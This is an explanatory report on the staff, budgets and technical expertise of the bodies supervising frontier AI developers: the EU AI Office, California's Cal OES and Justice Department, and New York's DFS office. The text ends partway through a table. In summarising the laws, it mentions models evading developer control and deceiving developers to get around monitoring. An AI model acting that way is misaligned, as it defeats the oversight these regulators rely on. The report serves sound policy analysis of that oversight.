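# Staff, budgets and technical expertise of the public bodies that supervise frontier AI developers

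## What the supervisors must do and how their capacity is measured

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models with more computing power than a threshold set by law. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that require these companies to write down how they control the gravest risks of their models, report serious incidents and answer to a public authority, the supervisory body. How much that body can do with the information it receives depends on its supervisory capacity, meaning its staff, its budget and the number of its people who understand how developers test a model.

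California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Officials who judge companies' claims about these risks may need to know some biology and computer security as well as machine learning.

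### Three laws and their supervisors

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different products run, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament. The Commission's AI Office does this work. Providers of the most capable models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also evaluate their models and assess large-scale risks.

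Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could deal with them only informally. Its power to compel them dates from 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, which the Act arranges in order of severity:

- Article 91 allows a request for information, a formal demand that a provider hand over documents or explain its practices.
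- Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model, if necessary through independent experts, and to demand access to the model and its source code for the purpose.
- Article 93 allows the Office to require corrective measures, up to withdrawal of the model from the market.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

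California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Two agencies share the supervision. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, receives developers' submissions but cannot sue for penalties itself. The California Department of Justice (California DOJ), headed by the Attorney General, enforces the law in court, where a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

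New York's RAISE Act takes its thresholds and much of its wording from California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and its duties and penalties start on 1 January 2027. The Act's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), now officially named DIGIT. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register there by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

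The DFS office has more authority than Cal OES. It can write regulations to implement the Act, and after notice and a hearing it can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration. New York's Attorney General must sue to obtain the heavier penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### What developers write, and who receives it

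Both states require developers to publish two kinds of document on their websites. In the safety framework, a large developer explains how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review it at least once a year. The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must include summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in both documents. They must keep the full text for five years, but neither statute requires them to send it to the supervisor.

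Other documents go straight to the authority. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, a term that covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

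California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be brief, since the statutes require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally.

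Large developers must also submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. These are the only regular filings about models that the public may never see. They are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform Cal OES, but in New York the DFS office must agree to the change. Current DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

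| Document | California | New York | Must the agency review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer's website | Developer's website | No |
| Transparency report | Developer's website | Developer's website | No |
| Critical safety incident report | To Cal OES within 15 days | To the DFS office within 72 hours | Yes |
| Summary of internal-use risk | To Cal OES, in confidence | To the DFS office, in confidence | No stated duty |
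| Registration (disclosure statement) | None | To the DFS office, at least every two years | No stated duty, but the office must publish a list of those who have filed |

In the EU, developers send more of their documents to the supervisor. The central document is the model report, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the Act, and signatories agree to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports. Meta has not signed, and according to Commission guidelines cited by Christoph, non-signatories should expect more requests for information. The Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Office.

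No agency in California or New York has a statutory duty to read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish. Under both laws, the agency "shall review" incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but neither law has a similar provision for these documents. Yet both make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, which nobody can establish without reading the framework. New York has partly closed this gap. Its law allows the DFS office to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. According to The Paypers, a new research centre at Binghamton University is to help the office review them, though this is an announced plan and not a legal duty.

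The confidential summaries are arguably the more serious omission. Journalists and researchers can read a published framework if officials do not. Both states exempt the internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so if the agency's staff do not read one, very probably nobody outside the company will. In Brussels, the AI Office may use the powers that Christoph describes but does not have to. He expected providers to watch whether it would request information routinely or only in exceptional cases.

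### Five measures of capacity

Published figures for the size of these bodies count different things, and five measures are worth keeping apart.

**Authorised positions** are posts that a budget pays for, whether or not anyone has been hired to fill them. Estimates of staffing needs usually use full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full time for a year.

**People in post** are the staff who actually work at a supervisory body. Counting only filled posts matters most when the body is new. New York announced the first full-time hire for its DFS office only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), about six months after the governor signed the final law.

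**Technical staff** are those who can judge a safety claim on its merits, because they have built or tested AI models or know a relevant field such as virology or network security. Job titles don't reliably identify them, since a "technology specialist" may spend the week working on policy papers or running the filing portal.

**Money for outside work** pays for evaluators, contractors and expert witnesses. It can make up for a small staff, although the supervisor's own employees still have to write the contracts and understand the results. New York charges large developers proportional shares of the cost of administering its law. SB 53 has no such charge.

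Experts need **access to models and computing** to test a claim rather than only read about it. Article 92 gives the AI Office a right to such access, and neither state statute has an equivalent. The Binghamton centre is to use the computing power of Empire AI, a state initiative, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026), but this does not guarantee that developers will let it test unreleased models.

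Staff counts for the same office can differ widely and still be correct, depending on what they include. In an invented example, an office has 100 authorised positions, of which 20 are vacant. Of the 80 people in post, 30 run grant programmes and international meetings, and 50 work on supervision. Those 50 are 25 lawyers, 15 policy officers and administrators, and 10 people with experience of testing AI models. If a developer submits an evaluation concluding that its new model could not help a novice make a pathogen more dangerous, only those 10 can check whether the test supports that conclusion. Even fewer can do so if the check requires expertise in biology.

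### Four levels of review

How many staff a supervisor needs also depends on what it intends to do with a filing. The supervisor can receive it, check that it is complete, judge whether its claims are true, or go to court over it.

Receiving reports is administrative work that takes the skills of a records office with good information security. Someone has to run a secure portal, log each report and quickly identify urgent ones. Both states also require the agency to restrict access to the internal-use summaries, which may describe weaknesses in a developer's controls.

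To check completeness, an official compares the document with the list in the statute, checking, for example, whether a framework covers all ten subjects or an incident report gives its reasons. A lawyer or a trained compliance officer can do this with a checklist and no knowledge of machine learning. They will notice if a framework has no section on the security of model weights, but will pass one whose section describes poor security.

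Technical staff are indispensable at the level of judging whether a claim is true. In the invented pathogen case, a reviewer would want to know whether the testers had switched off the model's safety training. A model that refuses to answer scores low on a test of dangerous knowledge, whatever it could do once somebody removed the refusals. The reviewer would also ask whether the model had the tools and the number of attempts that a real attacker would have, and who graded the answers. Such a review takes experience in evaluating models and knowledge of the field concerned, and it works much better with access to the model. Some incident reports are equally hard to judge, because a reviewer has to understand the logs and the monitoring system to tell whether a model deceived its developer or merely malfunctioned.

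Neither state statute defines "review", so an agency could argue that it meets its duty by checking that incident reports are complete. An agency without technical staff can do little more.

Litigation needs attorneys who can gather evidence, question witnesses and prove a violation. On 17 November 2026 New York's Attorney General announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical support to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the office was looking for attorneys to staff it. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state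 will need experts who can explain a model's evaluation to a judge in order to show that a claim about the model was false and that no reasonable developer would have made it. In the EU the Commission imposes the fine itself, so its lawyers must write a decision that can survive a challenge in court.

In both states, one agency reads the filings and a separate office sues, so the agency needs to pass suspicious documents to that office. SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES to send incident reports to other state agencies, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's clause covers both the reports and the summaries, and it requires the DFS office to consider sending them to the Attorney General.

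## The EU AI Office: staff, units and budget

The AI Office had about 145 employees in August 2026, a little more than two years after it opened. About half worked in the two units that supervise AI models, including roughly 40 in the AI Safety unit, which deals with the most capable models. The rest funded research, encouraged businesses to use AI and ran international projects. The Commission plans to add about 40 contract posts in 2027, but it appears to have requested them for new duties and is funding them from existing AI programmes.

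The Office is part of the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, rather than an independent agency, so its staff are Commission employees and its money comes from that department's budget lines. Outsiders have to piece together its size from press reports, answers to Parliament and the cost estimates that accompany draft laws.

### From a plan for 100 people to a staff of 145

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (European Commission, 2024) created the Office. The following week, Commission officials told member states' diplomats that it would need about 100 people. They planned to transfer 20 from within the Commission and recruit 80 from elsewhere, according to meeting minutes cited by Euronews (2024). Countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Office would be funded and whether it would have enough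 staff. The Commission replied that it had not counted on any additional financing in the EU's 2021–2027 budget.

By the end of May, the plan had grown to more than 140 staff, to be in place when the Office began work on 16 June 2024, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that target. One year after the launch, *The European AI Office*, on the EU's open-data portal data.europa.eu, described a team of "more than 100 experts". "Experts" may exclude administrative assistants, so the full headcount in mid-2025 could have been somewhat higher.

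The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In 2026, some time before August, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. In August 2026 a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

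The Office therefore grew by at most 20 people in most of a year, after planning to recruit 35 in a few months. Turnover explains some of the difference, since some new recruits replace people who leave. Transformer found from public LinkedIn posts that at least two members of the Office moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* still gives an older figure of "more than 125 staff". The page also mentions a political agreement of 7 May 2026, so the Commission has evidently updated the text without changing the headcount. Virkkunen's reply and the official's figure of 145 are better evidence for 2026.

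### Two of the six units supervise models

The European Commission lists six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. The units have very different jobs:

- **AI Safety**, unit A3, identifies the systemic risks of the most capable models and possible ways to reduce them.
- **Regulation and Compliance** contributes to investigations and sanctions, and works on the application of the AI Act across the EU.
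- **Excellence in AI and Robotics** funds research and development and coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to develop European models and build them into products.
- **AI for Societal Good** runs international projects in fields such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
- **AI Innovation and Policy Coordination** oversees the EU's AI strategy, follows investment trends and encourages companies to adopt AI.
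- **AI in Health and Life Science** covers the use of AI in those fields.

The descriptions of the research, societal-good and innovation units come from the Commission's 2024 announcement, which EUbusiness reproduced. The health unit seems to have been added later, because the Law Society Gazette did not mention it among the divisions planned in May 2024, but data.europa.eu listed it a year later.

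The AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units had a combined staff of 71 at the end of July 2026, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. If the whole Office had about 145 people, about 74 worked in the other four units, the advisers' posts and the management. None of those four units is responsible for supervising model providers. Their work is like that of a ministry of industry or research, so the total of 145 is a poor guide to how many people can understand a developer's model report.

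Even 71 is probably too high a count of the staff who deal with frontier developers, because the Regulation and Compliance unit also works on the rest of the AI Act, including the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment or policing. In November 2025 the Commission was preparing a dozen sets of guidance on the Act, most of them about high-risk systems, according to its proposal to amend the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The unit presumably writes much of that guidance. Nobody has published how the unit divides its time between general-purpose models and its other work.

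### Why the counts for the AI Safety unit differ

Virkkunen gave the highest count, saying that the Office had more than 140 staff, "including over 40 in its AI safety unit", most of them with technical backgrounds. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks had caused concern. Pisonero Hernández reported the answer for the news service Agence Europe in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

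Journalists reported slightly lower numbers that summer. On 28 July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. A few days later the Croatian site tportal, relaying a Politico article, reported 37 in unit A3. In September the *New York Times* reported about 40 people in the AI Safety unit, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

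| When (2026) | Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | Over 40 | AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández, from Virkkunen's reply |
| 28 July | 36 | Unit that evaluates the most advanced models | The Next Web |
| End of July | 71 | AI Safety plus Regulation and Compliance | Politis |
| About 1 August | 37 | Unit A3 (AI Safety) | tportal, from Politico |
| August | About 35 | People supervising the most powerful models, an outside estimate | Dagens PS |
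| 27 September | About 40 | AI Safety unit | Uuk, from the *New York Times* |

The figure of 71 is the easiest to explain because it covers two units. Subtracting the 36 or 37 people in AI Safety leaves 34 or 35 in Regulation and Compliance. Using Virkkunen's figure for AI Safety instead leaves 30 or fewer.

One new arrival could explain the difference between the figures of 36 and 37, which are a few days apart. Dagens PS attributes the estimate of 35 to a researcher outside the Commission. That estimate is a rounded version of the same number and adds no independent evidence.

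The gap between "over 40" and 36 or 37 is harder to explain. The Next Web did not name the unit it meant, but its description fits only AI Safety, so the figures cannot be for different units. They could differ because of their dates. The reply giving "over 40" came before the press counts, so the unit would have had to lose at least four people in the last weeks or months before its enforcement powers began. That is possible in a small team with people on temporary contracts, though no report mentions such a loss.

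It seems more likely that the counts use different definitions of staff. The Commission's workforce includes permanent officials, temporary staff, contract agents (employees on fixed or renewable contracts, outside the permanent civil service), national experts lent by member states, and agency staff. A reply to Parliament about "staff members" may include all of them, as well as administrative assistants, while a journalist's count may leave some of them out. tportal wrote of 37 "officials", although newspapers often use the word loosely. None of the reports explains exactly whom it includes, so this explanation is a guess. The *New York Times* figure of "about 40" fits either count.

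The gap between the two figures hardly matters for judging the unit's capacity. By either count, about 40 people are responsible for supervising the most capable models of every provider on the EU market, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

### How many of them are technical

Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the staff in the AI Safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means at least 19 people if the unit has 36 staff, or at least 21 if it has 41, and the number could be 30 or more. The Commission has not given a more exact number.

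Staff with a technical background may not be able to judge a safety claim, since the term could also describe an engineer who has never worked on AI. The emphasis on cybersecurity is reassuring for one of the four systemic risks that the Commission has singled out, the use of models for cyberattacks. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Pisonero Hernández's account of the reply gives no figure for staff who know biology or chemistry.

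Transformer reported that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office as a whole in two hiring rounds in 2024. Some of them may work outside the AI Safety unit, and some may have left since.

The staff members whose names are public have relevant experience. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the unit's first staff member, according to Transformer. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, where the government tests frontier models. Simon Möller, who leads the unit's work on AI safety, came from Google in Zurich. Wout Schellaert did safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023 and joined the Commission in early 2025, but he has already left, according to tportal.

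The head of the unit, Matthieu Delescluse, has no direct experience in AI safety. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and spent his career at the Commission working on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding. The Commission appointed him in January 2026, after a long vacancy. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, is now the Office's chief scientific adviser, as Politis reported.

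These few people are a poor sample of the unit, because the Commission does not publish the names of its junior officials and journalists mostly recognise those who already had a reputation in AI safety. Public records show that the unit has hired several people who know how developers test their models, but not whether it has five of them or twenty-five.

### The duties that the Digital Omnibus adds

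In November 2025, while the AI Office was still hiring for its original tasks, the Commission proposed giving it more. The proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, would mainly simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, but it would also move the supervision of many AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office.

A system, in the Act's terms, is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applicants. Under the Omnibus the AI Office supervises two large groups of systems in addition to the models:

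- systems built on a general-purpose model, where one company has developed both the system and the model;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that constitute one, even if the model comes from another company.

A frontier developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model thus answers to the AI Office for both the model and the chatbot. But national authorities still supervise certain systems, such as those of border-control authorities and financial institutions, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

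The European Commission lists the added tasks the Office will have to perform, including requesting documentation, datasets and sometimes source code, supervising tests in real-world conditions, handling serious incidents and complaints, and imposing penalties. The Office will also have to review cases in which a provider has classified its own system as not high-risk, and it will be responsible for any independent check the Act requires before a system can go on the market. From 2028 it is to run an EU-level sandbox, in which companies develop and test new systems under the regulator's supervision.

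The Commission gave two reasons for the transfer. Companies would deal with one regulator instead of possibly several, and the staff who evaluate a company's model would understand its products better. It also noted that member states were struggling to hire their own specialists. The argument about understanding products is plausible for frontier developers, since an evaluator who knows a model's weaknesses will know where to look in a chatbot built on it. But the efficiency depends on having enough evaluators, because the same people will have to cover both models and systems. The Commission listed the number of systems under supervision as one of its indicators of progress but did not estimate it, so nobody can check the staffing request against the expected workload.

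### What the 38 new posts are for

The Commission estimated in the financial statement accompanying the Omnibus that the new tasks would require 53 full-time equivalents, 15 from existing staff and 38 new.

The 15 people assigned to the new tasks are five officials, five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, three contract agents to set up the sandbox, and two people with IT and administrative profiles. They make up about a tenth of the Office, and the Commission acknowledged that its staff were already "fully allocated" to implementing the Act. The new tasks therefore leave less time for other work, unless the old work shrinks.

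The 38 new people are all external staff, mostly contract agents. One of the statement's notes describes 48 staff as "additional", but that number includes ten existing contract staff who would change tasks. The five officials bring the total to 53.

At the end of July 2026, the news agency AP reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office "with an additional 38 people", and Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 additional positions across the AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units during 2027. Politis also reported that the Commission had advertised contract positions in the two units.

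These are very probably the same posts, because the number in the AP report is identical to the one in the financial statement, 38 rounds to the "approximately 40" in Politis, and the type of contract matches. No source states this explicitly, but there is also no trace of the second batch that a total of almost 80 new posts would require. The 35 people the Office had planned to recruit by the end of 2025 are separate, since that plan was public before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

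The reports differ on timing. AP's wording suggests that the 38 staff were about to start monitoring AI companies, whereas Politis places the positions in 2027. The financial statement was based on six months of salaries in 2026, which implies a start around the middle of that year. The July 2026 advertisements suggest that the Commission is at least half a year behind its own plan, and the posts are at most authorised positions until it fills them.

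Neither the Commission's financial statement nor the two news reports divide the 38 positions by profession, so the number that will be technical is unknown. The Commission wrote that the new tasks would need procedures for enforcement, which is work for lawyers, as well as technical support for assessing systems. Politis does not report how many of the positions will go to each unit.

It is also uncertain how much the new staff will add to the supervision of frontier models. The Commission justified them entirely by the new duties. It described its existing staff as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", which implies that it saw no need for more people to supervise models. But five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the Office's resources were not growing in line with the scale and complexity of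 its tasks, according to The Next Web.

Some of the new posts are in the AI Safety unit, so part of the added capacity may well go to supervising models. If the Commission fills about 40 positions and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 110. People who start early in 2027 might have most of a year before the duties for high-risk systems add to the workload, since those duties apply only from 2 December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, from 2 August 2028. Other product rules apply sooner. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as machines since August 2026, and bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, before anyone starts in a post that opens in 2027.

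### Where the money comes from

The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets, and the current one ends in 2027. When the Commission proposes a law, it attaches a financial statement that estimates the law's cost and names the budget lines that will fund it. The statements for the AI Act and the Omnibus show how the Commission's view of the job has changed.

The Commission's first staffing estimate for the AI Act dates from the original proposal of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. It expected the Act to need ten posts, according to the text in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024). Five were for the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, and five, costing 0.76 million euros a year, were for DG CONNECT, a Commission department. The DG CONNECT staff would prepare 13 to 16 meetings, draft reports, continue policy work and keep in touch with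 national authorities, but their listed tasks did not include evaluating models. By July 2026, the two supervising units alone had about 14 times as many people as the five the Commission had planned for all of DG CONNECT.

The Omnibus statement of 2025 covers only the new duties. Its main sums, in millions of euros, are as follows:

| Purpose | Budget source | 2026 | 2027 | After 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
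| External staff and their support costs | Digital Europe programme, support line | 2.64 | 6.28 | 7.28 |
| Five officials and related costs | EU administrative budget | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Operations | Digital Europe programme, AI line | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| **Total** | | **4.11** | **7.75** | **8.25** |

The administrative budget of the EU institutions pays for officials, while the support line of Digital Europe pays for contract agents for the new tasks. Digital Europe is a spending programme mainly intended to help Europe develop and use digital technology.

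Almost none of this money is new. For 2026, the Commission planned to pay the contract staff from funds already in Digital Europe's support line. For 2027, it intended to take the money from the programme's AI line, which otherwise pays for AI projects. The half a million euros a year for operations was already set aside for the AI Office. The office's growth therefore reduces the EU's spending to promote AI, since both draw on the same limited programme. The Commission took the same approach in early 2024, when it told member states not to expect additional financing.

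Dividing the statement's salary totals by the number of people gives about 101,000 euros a year for a member of the external staff and 188,000 euros for an official. At the external staff rate, the 38 new posts cost about 3.8 million euros a year. The per-person figures are the Commission's budget averages, not take-home pay.

Based on the same averages, the annual payroll for all 145 people in the Office is roughly between 15 million euros, if all were contract staff, and 27 million, if all were officials. Transformer cites a budget of 46.5 million euros for the Office, a figure from the think tank Center for Future Generations, but does not specify the period or the spending it covers. The sum is too large for one year's payroll, so it probably covers several years or includes projects as well as salaries.

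In its Omnibus estimate, the Commission entered zero for IT spending in every year up to 2027. It planned to extend IT tools the Office was already developing, for tasks such as managing cases and registering systems, and to assign two existing staff members to run them.

From 2028 the new staff depend on the 2028–2034 budget. The statement lists 8.25 million euros for the period after 2027, which appears to be a yearly amount because it is close to one full year of salaries. Such figures are only indicative. In the 2021 statement, the Commission noted that the amounts after 2027 depended on whether the programmes continued and money was available. This uncertainty matters more for contract agents than for officials, because a spending programme pays for the agents' posts and its successor would have to take them over.

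### Large platforms pay for their supervision, but model providers do not

The Commission already runs one supervision scheme that does not depend on the general budget. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, it supervises very large online platforms and search engines, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 43 requires it to charge their providers an annual fee for each designated service to cover the estimated cost of supervision, as the EU General Court explained in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025).

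To set the fees, the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year, including staff and administration. It then divides that cost among the services according to their average number of monthly users, as SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) describes. No provider's fee may exceed 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year, according to Euronews (2025).

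The DSA fees for 2025 came to 58.2 million euros, up from 45 million for 2024, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision*. The 2025 fees were about five times the total that the Commission budgeted for the AI Office's new Omnibus duties in 2026 and 2027 combined. They also support a larger team. The Commission aimed to have 202 full-time equivalents working on the DSA by the end of 2025, according to Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, compared with the 71 people in the AI Office's two supervising units a few months later.

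Unlike New York's RAISE Act, the AI Act has no fee for supervising model providers, and the Omnibus proposal did not introduce one to pay for the added staff. In the financial statement, the Commission left the column for fee-financed posts empty.

Not all EU digital laws come with a supervisory fee. The Commission has no plans for one under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest technology companies, as PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* reported. TikTok, Meta and Google all challenged in court how the Commission calculated their shares of the DSA fee, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled its fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to SCL. TikTok had complained, among other things, that the Commission relied on flawed outside estimates of user numbers.

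If the AI Act copied the DSA formula, an AI developer running at a loss would also pay nothing, even with very high revenue, because the fee is capped at a share of profit. To collect money from all model providers, a fee would need a different cap, perhaps one based on revenue or on the computing power used in training.

The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, as Uuk notes, so OpenAI should owe the existing fee toward DSA costs in any year that follows a profitable one. That money would pay for supervising ChatGPT as an online service, but the AI Office's examination of the models behind it would still depend on the EU budget.

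## California: ten positions in two agencies

California's budget pays for ten positions to carry out SB 53. Two are at Cal OES, which receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries, and eight are at the California DOJ, which can sue developers. The ten positions cost about $2.8 million in the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2026, and about $2.7 million a year after that. The Legislature's descriptions of the positions do not mention machine learning, and it is unclear whether anyone has started work in them.

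### From the governor's request to the final budget

California's governor proposes a budget every January, and subcommittees of both houses of the legislature examine it before leaders negotiate a final version in June. The two requests for SB 53 went through this process unchanged.

The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) of 5 March lists both items among those that the agencies would not present at the hearing. The subcommittee's staff suggested leaving them open for now. The committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) of 28 May lists them for a vote without discussion, and the staff recommended approving both in full. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* did the same.

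Legislative leaders and Governor Gavin Newsom announced the final agreement on 26 June. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report 2026-2027 Budget* (2026), published the next day, gives the same positions and amounts as the January request:

| Agency | Authorised positions | 2026–27 | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 |
| California DOJ | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million |
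| **Total** | **10** | **$2.8 million** | **$2.7 million** |

The report came out two days before the Legislature was due to vote, so these are the sums both sides had agreed on. A late change is possible but unlikely.

All of this money comes from the General Fund, the state's main tax-funded account. Developers pay no fees towards it. The funding is "ongoing", meaning it continues every year unless the Legislature decides otherwise. But funding for the posts will have to compete with schools and health care, and the state expects an operating deficit of $8.4 billion in 2029–30.

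Some of DOJ's other new work is paid for from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which collects penalties from consumer-protection cases. That fund would not have been a safer source, because the state borrowed $280 million from it over two years to support the General Fund, and the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reported a projected balance of only $1.9 million for 2026–27.

### What the ten posts are for

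The two people at Cal OES are to set up one channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and another for developers to submit their confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Cal OES must also report its findings on critical incidents to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

The request describes how Cal OES will receive documents but does not mention assessing them. SB 53 requires the agency to review developers' incident reports, so the same two people will presumably do that too. At $309,000 per position, the budget probably includes some money for the reporting system or contractors, although the committees did not publish a breakdown.

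They may be able to ask colleagues for help. Cal OES oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the same budget gives the agency two more positions to write a guide to sharing information about AI and cybersecurity that another new law, AB 979, requires. Someone from the centre could probably make sense of a report that hackers had stolen a model's weights, but would find it harder to interpret a report that a model had deceived its developer. The money for the AB 979 positions is also temporary, with $717,000 in the first year, $463,000 in the second and nothing listed after that.

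The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an August 2025 analysis of the bill's cost, gives the best description of the California DOJ jobs, though it predates the budget. It lists attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the department's Consumer Protection Section, as well as outside consultants. The committee analyzed a version of the bill that still required developers to undergo audits. But the Senate's budget staff found DOJ's 2026 request "roughly consistent" with the earlier estimates, so the mix of jobs has probably not changed much.

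This is a normal team for suing companies. The Consumer Protection Section belongs to the division that also handles antitrust, corporate fraud and environmental cases, and its attorneys know how to obtain documents and prove that a company misled the public. The IT specialists are the only listed staff who might have a technical background, and in a law office they may well spend their time managing electronic evidence. If DOJ needs someone to explain why a developer's test of a model was inadequate, it will most likely rely on one of the consultants.

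DOJ gave more detail about a smaller team in the same budget, which gives an idea of how much eight people can do. To pursue illegal online gambling, it asked for two deputy attorneys general, a legal secretary, and money for expert witnesses and for financial and software consultants. It expects this team to litigate one or two cases at a time, each taking around three years. If half of the eight SB 53 posts are for attorneys, the same ratio suggests DOJ could handle two to four cases at once, which is reasonable for a law that applies to so few companies.

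The SB 53 team may have less money for experts than the gambling team, however. It costs $275,000 per position, while the gambling team costs about $367,000, including consultants. Part of the difference could come from the SB 53 team having a larger share of lower-paid support staff. But a dispute over whether a model was dangerous would need at least as much expert evidence as one over whether an app counted as a casino.

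### How large ten positions are

The January budget proposed 1,914 positions for Cal OES and 6,093 for the California DOJ. SB 53 accounts for roughly one position in a thousand at Cal OES and a slightly larger share at DOJ.

Such small shares are normal for a new law. Other items in the same budget are a fairer comparison:

| Purpose | Agency | Positions | 2026–27 | Per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
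| **SB 53** | Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 | $309,000 |
| AB 478, pets in evacuations | Cal OES | 3 | $668,000 | $223,000 |
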